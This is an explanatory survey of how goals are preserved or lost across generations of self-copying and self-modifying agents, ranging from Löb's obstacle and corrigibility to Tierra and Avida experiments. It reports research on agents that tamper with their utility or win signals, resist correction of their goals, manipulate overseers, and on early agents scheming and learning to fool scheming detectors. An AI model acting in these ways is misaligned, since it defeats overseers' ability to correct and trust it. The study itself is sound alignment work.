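Selection doesn't require variation to be random. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which individuals can inherit traits or acquire them, by chance or from the environment, and may or may not pass them on. In the model, the genotype is whatever passes between generations, so an agent's notes would qualify as well as DNA does. The calculation of how a favoured variant spreads also applies to edited agents. A note that gives its carriers 10% more offspring takes 73 generations to spread from 0.1% to half the population, whether an agent wrote it on purpose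 or by mistake.

The formula for exact copies works less well when a parent rewrites its notes, because a rewrite may change thousands of symbols at once and an error rate per symbol then means little. A better quantity is the probability that a whole rewrite preserves the aim. If that probability is 99% each time, the aim has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites, and at 99.9% the chance is about 90%. This calculation assumes that rewrites are independent, but a parent whose aim has shifted may judge its edits by the new aim and move further in the same direction. A parent that still understands the original aim may also repair a mistake that its own parent made.

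The neutral calculation fails because it assumes that a change starts in one agent and spreads only through that agent's descendants. But a thousand copies that run on the same model and meet the same kind of reviewer may all write the same note in the same week. The whole population then changes in one generation, without one variant displacing the others. A large population gives no protection against this. Comparing the copies with each other would not reveal the change, because they would all agree, so they would have to be compared with the original.

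In a numerical example by Lo and Zhao, directed change is much faster than selection alone. The environment changes so that the best probability of choosing a certain action rises from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to reduce the resulting loss of growth to 1% of its initial value. If the other individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result, it takes about 22 generations. If they also try out one variant of themselves per generation before learning, it takes 6.2.

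Selection alone would be faster than learning in the long run if learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. The model also leaves out mutation and assumes learning always moves towards its target, so the times don't show how often real agents would damage their goals by accident. They measure how quickly a population reaches a target, which is a measure of goal fidelity only if the target is the original goal.

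Learning also weakens selection in the model, because individuals that learn become more alike, so selection has fewer differences to act on. Selection corrects for a bad evaluator more slowly when the evaluator's error is smaller. In the earlier example, with a right share of 80% and an evaluator's share of 60%, a well-adapted lineage that started at 0.1% of the population would need about 75 generations on average to reach half. If the evaluator's share were 79%, the misled lineage would fall behind by only about 0.03% per generation, and the well-adapted lineage would need about 22,600 generations to reach half.

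## Arguments that an agent can pass its goal to a successor

Copying errors happen whether or not anyone wants them, but an agent that designs its successor can predict what the successor would do and reject any design that would pursue a different goal. Whether this preserves the goal depends on how the agent judges its options and how much it can know about a successor that may be more capable than itself.

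### Why an agent would keep its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent acts to bring about outcomes with high scores. A future version with a different utility function would work towards different outcomes, which would probably score lower on the agent's current one. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its utility function and pass it on to its successors.

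Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this argument works only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. With each action in their model, the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function that its next version will use.

Suppose the research agent must choose between two successors, each of which would write 100 reports. One has the original goal. It would get 90 reports right, and reviewers would accept those 90. The other has the goal of getting its reports accepted. It would get only 70 right, but reviewers would accept 95. The choice depends on the kind of agent that makes it:

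- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goal and predicts what each successor will really do. It chooses the faithful successor, because 90 correct reports are better than 70.
- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the goal it will have by then. It chooses the unfaithful successor, which scores 95 by its own goal, while the faithful one scores 90.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal but assumes that its future choices will be the same whatever it changes. It expects the same results from both successors, so it may choose either.

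Everitt and his co-authors proved that a hedonistic agent does best, by its own standard, if it adopts a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, after which it has no reason to win. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it would foresee losing games. They also proved that if a realistic agent chooses perfectly at the start, all its later versions act perfectly by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they gain by it. The later theorem by Everitt and his co-authors also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

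The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor might behave badly after a fault made it do something it hadn't chosen. It protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. It also assumes that the world doesn't react to a change in the agent's goal. If others can read that goal, an agent vulnerable to blackmail could benefit from adopting a goal that would make it never pay.

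A parent may also have no available successor with both the right goal and the right abilities. If the research agent's unfaithful successor ran on a better model and got 95 reports right, a realistic parent would choose it over the faithful one, and that choice would be correct given the parent's goal. But the unfaithful successor would then choose the next successor by how many reports reviewers accept.

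An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. If someone had typed 90 hours instead of 10 into the original goal, a realistic agent would resist the correction, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the parent chooses imperfectly

Real agents don't choose perfectly, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that small lapses in choice can grow. Suppose an agent can gain at most one point per step and values each step 1% less than the one before. The most it can expect from the future is then 100 points. If its choices may fall up to 0.01 points short of the best, the greatest possible loss after t steps is

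0.01 / 0.99^(t − 1),

up to a maximum of 100. The loss can reach one point by about step 459 and all 100 points by about step 917. With a discount of 10% per step, the agent can lose everything by about step 67.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A disaster far enough ahead barely lowers the value the agent calculates today, so an agent that tolerates small losses in that value may make a change that ruins a distant descendant.

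Errors in what the agent knows or values don't grow this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 points per step, it loses at most two points out of 100. It passes on the slightly wrong goal unchanged, because it judges that any further change would make things worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and his co-authors don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. But the results show that an agent with every reason to preserve its goal can still lose it through its own small lapses. Results can also get worse without any change in the goal. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a self-improving system's true score falls because it optimizes a stand-in for its objective.

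### Löb's theorem

A realistic agent has to predict its successor's behaviour. This is hard if the successor is more capable, since a parent that could work out its successor's every move would have little need for it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, addresses this problem. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it in later versions, so that it repeats like tiles across a floor. They wanted results that hold even when the parent can't predict exactly what the successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

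Suppose the research agent may start a successor only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that everything the successor does will be safe. To keep the example small, "safe" means that a calculation finishes within 10 hours. The successor is as strong a reasoner as its parent and follows the same kind of rule, running a calculation only after it finds a proof in T that the calculation is safe. The parent might reason like this:

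1. If the successor runs a calculation, T proves that the calculation is safe.
2. If T proves that a calculation is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every calculation that the successor runs is safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step looks harmless, but T can't prove it in general. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed inside T, that T proves φ. Then:

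If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ itself.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
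2. With the assumption, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
3. The statement □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T can check this proof too, so T ⊢ □ψ, and step 2 then gives T ⊢ φ.

For the research agent, φ is "this calculation is safe". If T could prove the parent's second step for every calculation, it could prove every calculation safe, including one that takes 90 hours. A sound system can't do that. The parent can therefore approve only calculations that it can prove safe without relying on the successor's judgement.

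The parent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can prove all three steps about a successor that uses T. But that successor can trust only a successor that uses a still weaker system. A lineage that starts 100 levels above T reaches T after 100 generations. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although the usual aim is to build more capable successors.

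### Ways around the obstacle

The parent could check each of the successor's proofs itself. This is safe, but the parent then has to keep up with its successor, which defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable one.

The parent could instead prove a weaker claim, that the successor will act only on proofs in T. This follows directly from the successor's code, and the successor can prove the same about its own offspring. But every generation must then reason in T, and the parent has shown only that its descendants' actions will be provably safe in T, not that they will be safe.

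Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of length at most k. For large enough k, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a short proof, then the system has a short proof of the statement. This version can also be used to show that two copies of a program will cooperate, even if each cooperates only when it finds a short proof that the other will. The theorem applies because a short proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate.

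Full self-trust would bring a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a button one day. If the agent could prove that its successor will make sure this happens, the agent could leave the job to the successor. The successor could then do the same, and nobody would ever press the button.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile according to its current utility function. It seems to face Löb's obstacle whenever the rewritten program would itself act on proofs. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests rewrites instead of requiring proof.

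*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows more broadly that no general procedure can decide whether a property of a self-modifying system will survive its next change. Someone would have to certify the system again after each change, and the new system would be acting before the certificate was ready. If the supervisor that issues the certificate also modifies itself, it needs a supervisor of its own. But a parent doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible successor. It can consider only designs simple enough to verify, although this means rejecting many good ones.

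*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up full certification and proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A parent that reasons with probabilities only has to expect that leaving a decision to its successor will turn out at least as well as fixing the decision in advance. It doesn't have to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. Abram Demski gave this as the reason for losing interest in approaches that start from Löb's theorem, in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*.

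Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched tiling theorems for agents of this kind. They first had to address the fact that a parent may want its successor to decide differently even when both have the same goal. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides afresh will refuse. A parent that foresees the bet would therefore build a successor that decides differently from itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly concludes that an agent following causal decision theory, which picks the action with the best effects, would choose to replace that theory with another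 decision rule.

Demski and his co-authors avoid this by using updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Such an agent pays the $10. Their easiest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to every situation in a single decision. This shows little about trust, because the agent has no later decisions to trust.

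Their main theorem covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and doesn't know in advance what it will choose elsewhere. It knows only that it will follow the same decision rule. Under certain conditions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its later behaviour. The conditions are demanding:

- The environment rewards what an agent does and not how it thinks.
- Each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications.
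- The agent's separate decisions fit together. Otherwise, an agent that would earn $10 for pressing green twice or $5 for pressing red twice might press red because it expects its other self to press red.
- The agent's estimate of how well its best choice will turn out is at least as high as the true value, even before it knows what the choice is. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

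They call their proofs mathematical sketches and consider the last condition almost a breach of the Vingean principle.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that condition for agents that learn from repeated decisions. If the agent's estimates are slightly wrong, its preference for modifying itself is at most the sum of the errors. This preference averages out to zero as the agent learns. The result still depends on further assumptions about either how the agent's choices in different situations are related or how much it explores.

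A lineage can lose its goal even if its average error goes to zero. An agent could make a bad modification at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still go to zero. If one of those modifications permanently replaced the goal, later rounds would not restore it. Demski and his co-authors recognize the related limit that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is when it never sees all the consequences.

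So far the theorems cover idealized agents with explicit utility functions. A language model has no utility function that anyone can read and compare with its successor's, which is one reason other researchers have turned to less formal arguments.

### Agents that want correction

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents may not need to copy a goal exactly if they pass on a willingness to accept correction. An agent is corrigible if it helps its overseer find and fix its mistakes. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if the agent doesn't yet share them perfectly. An agent with only a rough idea of what the overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate, so errors should shrink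 over the generations. For example, an agent that obeys only polite instructions would obey a polite request to build a successor that obeys all instructions.

This works only if corrections outpace new errors. Suppose each generation adds one unit of error, and the overseer and the agent together remove 20% of the inherited error. The total rises until it levels off at five units, where the amount removed equals the amount added. With no correction, it would reach 100 units after 100 generations.

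Suppose an agent with more than ten units of error no longer wants correction. At one new unit per generation, the lineage stays well below that limit. At three, the error passes ten in the fifth generation and correction stops, although the error would have settled at 15 if correction had continued. In this case, the goal's survival depends on how quickly errors arise as well as on how good the first agent was.

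Critics doubt that every error can be corrected. If an agent obeys only polite instructions, the overseer can see the fault, and the agent still wants to improve. But a fault in the agent's wish to be corrected may persist, and one might appear over enough generations. A capable agent might also talk its overseer into approving its errors. Defenders reply that the overseer would object to such manipulation if asked, so a corrigible agent would recognize it as a mistake. This reply assumes that the agent already understands that the overseer doesn't want to be manipulated, and that it reports its intentions honestly.

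*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the "basin" as an abstract way of thinking about engineers who test a system, understand its problems and design fixes. If so, only that work corrects drift in the goals of a lineage of agents, and any error that the tests miss remains.

A designer can also state the requirement on successors explicitly. Nayebi (2026) includes "corrigible progeny" in a list of formal conditions for a safe agent, meaning that any successor the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. This condition covers only shutdown commands, so the rest of the goal can still change.

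Corrigible descendants stay faithful to their overseer and, unlike Omohundro's agent, keep the original goal only as long as the overseer does. If the overseer of the research agents decides that they should check physics instead of materials science, corrigible descendants will switch.

### Induction over generations

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed that people could safely hand AI development over to AI agents, one generation at a time. He argues by induction that if the first agents are trustworthy, and each generation can build a slightly more capable generation that is also trustworthy, then all later generations will be trustworthy. No agent has to check a successor far more capable than itself.

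*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an example of one step, in which agents that can reliably do research tasks that take a person 12 months build an agent for 24-month tasks. Several of the older agents can grade the new one together, or they can test it on hard questions whose answers they have and it doesn't.

Mathematical induction requires each step to preserve the property completely. If each step preserves it with 99% probability, the property has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The same problem arises when an agent repeatedly rewrites its notes. An inductive argument that the goal will survive therefore needs a bound on the total risk of losing it across all generations. One way to get that bound is for each generation to be more careful than the last. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at every step, to 0.5%, then 0.25%, the goal's chance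 of survival never falls below about 98%.

A goal is also more likely to survive if it passes through fewer steps. If each generation doubles the length of task it can handle, 12 steps lead from three-month tasks to tasks of about 1,000 years. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance of it surviving all 12 is about 89%. This favours Clymer's plan over a lineage like the research agent's, which might go through 100 generations of copying without becoming any more capable.

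Clymer accepts that errors might compound if nobody looked out for them, but expects trustworthy agents to do so. A varied population of agents could notice and repair each other's faults, much as in Christiano's argument. Variety matters because identical copies might all change together, leaving no one to object. Clymer only requires the agents to maintain their safety as well as they would under human overseers. Human overseers also make mistakes, so meeting this standard would not guarantee that the original goal survives.

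Other objections concern whether a step works. One commenter pointed out that a group of safe parts does not always make a safe whole, and that some long tasks can't be split among agents who each work briefly. The commenter added that the research organization Ought had tried dividing tasks in roughly this way and that it "did not work at all". Clymer replied that the plan with many short-term agents was only an illustration, and that early agents would more likely train their successors on problems whose answers a computer can check. Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones will train an agent to exploit their errors of judgement. Training on checkable problems avoids this for those problems, but the agent must then behave as well on questions that nobody can check.

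The first generation is the hardest part, because the inductive argument has no valid starting point if those agents only pretend to be trustworthy. Critics in the discussion expect early agents to scheme, and they warn that training against signs of scheming would mainly teach agents to hide them. One reply is to use a scheming detector only to reject models, not to train them, which gives models less chance to learn how to fool it. Clymer agreed that preventing this pretence in the first agents is the main problem to solve, and thought that experiments could make progress on it. If it isn't solved, the methods that would preserve a good goal could also pass a hidden one to later generations.

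## Experiments with self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida

Self-copying programs can evolve without reasoning about their successors or anything else. Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have run such programs on simulated computers, in some cases for hundreds of thousands of generations, and recorded which inherited functions last. The programs compete for the processor time they need to execute their instructions. A program that gets more processor time, or needs less, copies itself sooner.

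### Core World and Tierra

Core World, an early attempt to evolve self-copying programs, produced no evolution. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues based it on Core War, a 1984 game in which players write programs that compete for control of a shared memory. In Core World, copying errors were supposed to change the programs instead of human programmers. Hasegawa (2015) recounts in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* that nothing protected a program's memory, so programs easily overwrote one another. Random changes also tended to leave a program unable to copy itself.

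The ecologist Thomas Ray recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that several scientists expected random changes to turn any machine code into junk. Ray responded by building Tierra, a simulated computer with a language that better tolerates such changes. It first ran on 3 January 1990. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the language, which has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program searches nearby memory for a matching pattern of markers, so a jump can still work after the code has moved.

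Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has a block of memory that only it can write to, which prevents the overwriting that ruined Core World, but any program can read and execute code anywhere. The system gives each program a short turn on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up faster if they make errors, so old and faulty programs are usually deleted first.

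Tierra introduces mutations in three ways. It flips random bits throughout the memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly. Ray's first program had 80 instructions, so between 3% and 8% of its offspring would contain a copying error.

### Parasites, immunity and cheats

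The 80-instruction ancestor only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of that size, copies itself into the block and releases the offspring.

A single flipped bit can make the marker in front of the copying code match the marker at the program's end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, without the copying code. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it can copy itself by executing the copying code of a complete program nearby. Ray called such programs parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run and multiplied quickly because they had only 45 instructions to copy. They could not take over, because they died off whenever complete programs became scarce.

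Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. When Ray put one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, the parasite's descendants soon disappeared. Later a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live alongside the resistant programs, although 14 others of the same length could not.

Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite executed a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. The parasite's instructions could remain intact because only its working data had changed. The research agent is vulnerable to a similar problem if another agent can write to its notes.

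The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Among the remaining closely related programs, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only next to others like itself, because neighbours passed control of the processor to each other. Cheating programs of 27 instructions then appeared between these neighbours and took control as it passed. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

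Ray had not planned any of this. At first, a program's success depended mainly on how efficiently it copied itself. Once other programs could exploit it, its success also depended on which programs were nearby. Faithful agents that initially reproduce fastest might therefore lose that advantage when a new kind of agent appears, even if the designer changes none of the rules.

### What Tierra's programs lost

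In runs that favoured small size, Ray's programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and the number of steps needed to make a copy fell from 839 to 146. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. The ancestor had no function besides copying, so these runs could not show whether a useful extra function would have survived. But an extra function that did nothing for reproduction would have made copying slower, and selection would have favoured programs without it.

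Programs improved fastest when about one in four mutated in each generation. When half or all of them mutated, the population often died out.

Turning off mutation in Tierra did not stop evolution when parasites were present. The parasites copied inaccurately, moving pieces of code between programs, so offspring still differed from their parents. To stop evolution, Ray also had to require that offspring match their parents. An operator who eliminates storage errors may therefore still see heritable changes if agents can run or copy one another's material.

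Program length could also change abruptly after a long period of stability. In runs where size brought no advantage, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions.

### Rewarded functions in Avida

Avida, in development since 1993, borrows much from Tierra but gives each program its own memory and place on a grid. A new program takes a nearby place and replaces any program already there. Programs can't normally run their neighbours' code, so they have fewer ways to exploit one another. Experimenters can also reward chosen functions with extra processor time, and so compare what happens to a function with and without a reward.

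In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs in Avida with extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it, coordinated with many other instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processor time by 32. The simplest functions doubled it, and the others multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16. Rewards for different functions were multiplied together, but each function was rewarded only once in a program's life.

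Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing when a program copied it, and each offspring had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At these rates, about 80% of the ancestor's offspring would be exact copies. Each run lasted for the equivalent of 15,873 of the ancestor's generations.

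EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, and in 124 of 360 populations when one or two of the simpler functions were not. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though more variants arose in these than in the populations with all nine rewards. EQU evolved from parts of simpler functions, and without rewards for those functions, selection did not preserve the parts.

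Lenski and his colleagues traced one successful lineage step by step. The first program in it that performed EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were essential to the function, so that disabling any one of them destroyed it. At the experiment's error rate, changes to those 35 instructions would affect about 8% of offspring. Without selection, fewer than one in 6,000 lines of descent would avoid such a change for 100 generations. Yet EQU lasted to the end of the run, for the equivalent of about 11,500 of the ancestor's generations, because programs that lost it also lost most of their processor time.

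Lenski and colleagues did not withdraw the reward for EQU after EQU evolved, so they did not measure how fast the function would disappear without it. The estimate above leaves out insertions and deletions, which would speed up the loss, and rare changes that restore the function, which would slow it down.

Programs sometimes lost functions that were rewarded. In the traced lineage, one mutation destroyed a simple function called NAND, and the next created EQU but destroyed another function, AND. Losing both functions cut the program's processor time by a factor of eight, but EQU multiplied it by 32, for a net fourfold gain. EQU also depended on the mutation that destroyed NAND, because it disappeared when the experimenters reversed that mutation. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it destroyed at least one other function.

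An agent with several aims could lose one of them in a similar way. If a change to the research agent greatly increased the number of reports it finished but removed its limit on computing time, selection could favour the change even if the agent was also rewarded for keeping to the limit. In the traced lineage, the lost logic functions later evolved again, and from step 306 of 344 its programs performed all nine. This was possible because the functions were still rewarded.

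### Error-tolerant programs and evolved mutation rates

Researchers also used Avida to test "survival of the flattest", the prediction that programs that copy themselves more slowly but tolerate mutations better win when errors are common. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high as the other's. In 12 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program outcompeted the faster one once the mutation rate was high enough.

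The slower programs had evolved where errors were common, and mutations harmed their reproduction less. The other 28 pairs did not differ enough in speed for as clear a test.

This tolerance protects only functions that affect reproduction. An agent could evolve to survive almost any error in its goal text by ignoring the text.

Selection can also change the mutation rate. In 2008 Jeff Clune and colleagues measured which mutation rate let Avida populations adapt best over a long period, then allowed the rate to evolve. It settled far below the best rate. But in a simplified world where programs could keep improving without first getting worse, the rate evolved close to the best value. Most mutations with any effect do harm immediately, whereas a harmful stepping stone, like the loss of NAND before EQU, brings a benefit only later, if at all.

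The low mutation rates that evolved are encouraging for someone trying to preserve a goal. If the same process copies the whole program, selection for copying the reproductive parts accurately will also protect parts that do nothing for reproduction, but it would not protect a goal that obstructs reproduction.

### How von Neumann's design broke down in Avida

Avida's ordinary programs copy themselves by self-inspection. Hasegawa built a program that instead follows von Neumann's design, with 322 instructions of working machinery and a description of 322 symbols. The machinery first builds the offspring's machinery by decoding the description with a table that assigns an instruction to each symbol. It then copies the description. The whole process takes 52,218 steps.

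Hasegawa ran the program 30 times, allowing only changes of a single instruction or symbol. Each run lasted about 29 of the original program's generations. The original remained the most common program in 20 runs. A mutant with a changed description overtook it in six runs, and a program with changes only in its machinery overtook it in the other four.

Hasegawa traced one of the six mutants in full. A single changed symbol in the description had replaced one instruction in the next generation's machinery:

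1. The decoding routine should repeat 322 times, once for each symbol, and keeps track of its progress with a stack of stored numbers. The mutation replaced an instruction that puts a number back on the stack with one that subtracts 1 from it.
2. With a number missing from the stack, the routine read the wrong values and stopped after two rounds. It had written the offspring's first instruction correctly and its second one wrongly.
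3. The copying routine should then have started at the beginning of the description. Because of the missing number, it started at the second instruction of the whole program.
4. It copied everything from there to the end, 643 instructions and symbols in all, and wrote over the one mistake that the decoding routine had made.

The mutant made a complete copy of itself by copying its machinery directly. This took 22,172 steps, less than half as many as the original design needed. When Hasegawa put the two programs into the same world with mutation turned off, the mutant replaced the original. The other five mutants had changes in the same routine and took almost the same number of steps. They were probably self-copiers too, but Hasegawa did not trace them in full.

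The mutant still carried a description in which 321 of the 322 symbols (99.7%) matched the original, but the description no longer determined how the offspring were built. Correcting the one changed symbol would not have repaired the line, because the mutant would have gone on copying its faulty machinery. Similarly, a line of agents could pass on an almost perfect goal text long after the agents had stopped consulting it.

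The four programs with changes only in their machinery may have broken down in a similar way. Offspring do not normally inherit such changes, but they do if a change makes the program copy its machinery directly. Hasegawa suspected that some or all of the four were self-copiers.

Few mutations have this effect. Hasegawa tested all 8,694 possible changes to one symbol of the description. About 10% gave programs that could sustain a growing population, and at most 58 of these were fast self-copiers. At the experiment's mutation rate, such a self-copier would arise about once in 2,700 copies, which is more than once per generation in a full world of 3,600 programs. Self-copiers reproduce more than twice as fast, so they can soon take over.

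McMullin and Hasegawa had not expected a single mutation to cause the breakdown, since reproduction requires several coordinated steps. They called the breakdown essentially irreversible because self-copiers are not immediately disadvantaged by skipping the decoding. The result depends on how easy Avida makes copying, and Hasegawa suggested removing the self-copiers' speed advantage or designing a program without Avida's special copying instruction.

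### Sterile offspring and a shrinking code in Tierra

Baugh (2015), in *Implementing von Neumann's architecture for machine self reproduction*, put the design into Tierra and saw more varied outcomes. Some lines turned into self-copiers, as in Avida. Others produced what Baugh called pathological constructors, which keep making offspring that can't reproduce. This can happen when a program's machinery is sound but its description is damaged. If several such programs are active at once, their sterile offspring can fill the memory and displace every program that still reproduces.

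The table that programs use to decode their descriptions changed more slowly. In *Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype mapping in a von Neumann Self-reproduction*, Baugh and Mc Mullin gave the ancestor a table of 64 instructions, of which it needed only 28 to reproduce. During a Tierra run of about 250,000 generations, extra copies of the needed instructions replaced all 36 unneeded ones.

Chance alone should change unused entries, but the change went in one direction because a program uses its own table to build its offspring's. Suppose that symbol 50 stands for instruction 50, which the program doesn't need, and an error in the description changes that entry to instruction 12, which it does need. In a program with the altered table, symbol 50 means instruction 12. If a later error restores the original symbol in the description, the program looks up symbol 50, finds instruction 12 and writes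 that into the offspring's table, which is therefore still wrong even though the description is correct again.

Baugh found that such a loss could be reversed only if a very specific accident in a program's machinery happened alongside the change to the description. Baugh and Mc Mullin compared the accumulating losses to Muller's ratchet. A saved copy of the description alone would not undo them, because a program with the altered table would read the copy in the new way. Restoring an agent's original goal may likewise require saving both the goal text and the model that reads it.

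The ancestor in these runs had no F, von Neumann's term for machinery that serves a purpose other than reproduction. If it had carried an F that needed one of the 36 instructions but didn't help with reproduction, its descendants would eventually have been unable to build F, even from a perfect description.

### Functions without aims

None of these programs contains a representation of a goal. A program in Avida performs the logic function EQU because its instructions produce the right output, and nothing in it identifies EQU as something to achieve. If a mutation breaks the function, the program does not look for another way to perform it, whereas an agent that can read its goal text might. Experimenters can compare an ancestor's code and outputs with its descendant's, but there are no goals to compare.

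The Avida experiments show that a function may outlast the code that first performed it. After the logic function EQU appeared in the traced lineage, its descendants inherited another 233 steps of genetic change. Of these steps, 62 increased the programs' expected reproduction, 132 did not affect it and 39 reduced it, yet the last program still performed EQU. The 23 populations that evolved EQU also performed it with different code, and needed between 17 and 43 instructions to do so. A lineage can therefore keep a function despite low copy fidelity, provided that the function continues to help it reproduce.

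The reward for EQU was also unusually accurate. Avida checked all 32 bits of the output and gave no reward if any were wrong, so a program could hardly earn the reward without computing EQU. Few real goals are so easy to check. The research agents' reviewers, for instance, can miss mistakes.

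## Experiments in which the inherited trait is a goal

Unlike the programs in Avida, some simulated creatures rate outcomes as better or worse. They inherit their way of rating separately from their behaviour, so experimenters can track each over many generations. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991). *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, a review by Mitchell and Forrest (1993), describes the creatures and the main results. The 1991 paper gave few settings and no code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world from the paper's description for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

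### Creatures that inherit a sense of good and bad

The creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls they can bump into. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or a carnivore kills it. A creature with enough energy reproduces, either by copying its genome with some mutations or by mixing its genome with a neighbour's. No one scores the creatures or picks parents, so these are ecosystem conditions.

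Each creature has two small neural networks:

- The *evaluation network* turns what the creature senses into one number, which says how good its situation is. Its weights come from the genome and never change during the creature's life.
- The *action network* chooses which of four directions to move in. It starts with inherited weights, which then change as the creature learns.

After each move, the creature compares its new evaluation with the previous one. It becomes more likely to repeat the move in similar circumstances if the evaluation rose, and less likely if it fell. In the rebuilt world, stepping towards a plant three cells away raises the plant's signal from 0.67 to 0.83. If the evaluation network gives a positive weight to plants in the north, a step towards one raises the evaluation and the creature learns to approach food. A mutation that makes the weight negative causes the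 same step to lower the evaluation, so the creature learns to walk away from food.

The rebuilt evaluation network has 28 inputs and one output, so a creature's entire goal consists of 28 weights. Offspring inherit the weights their parent was born with and none of what it learned.

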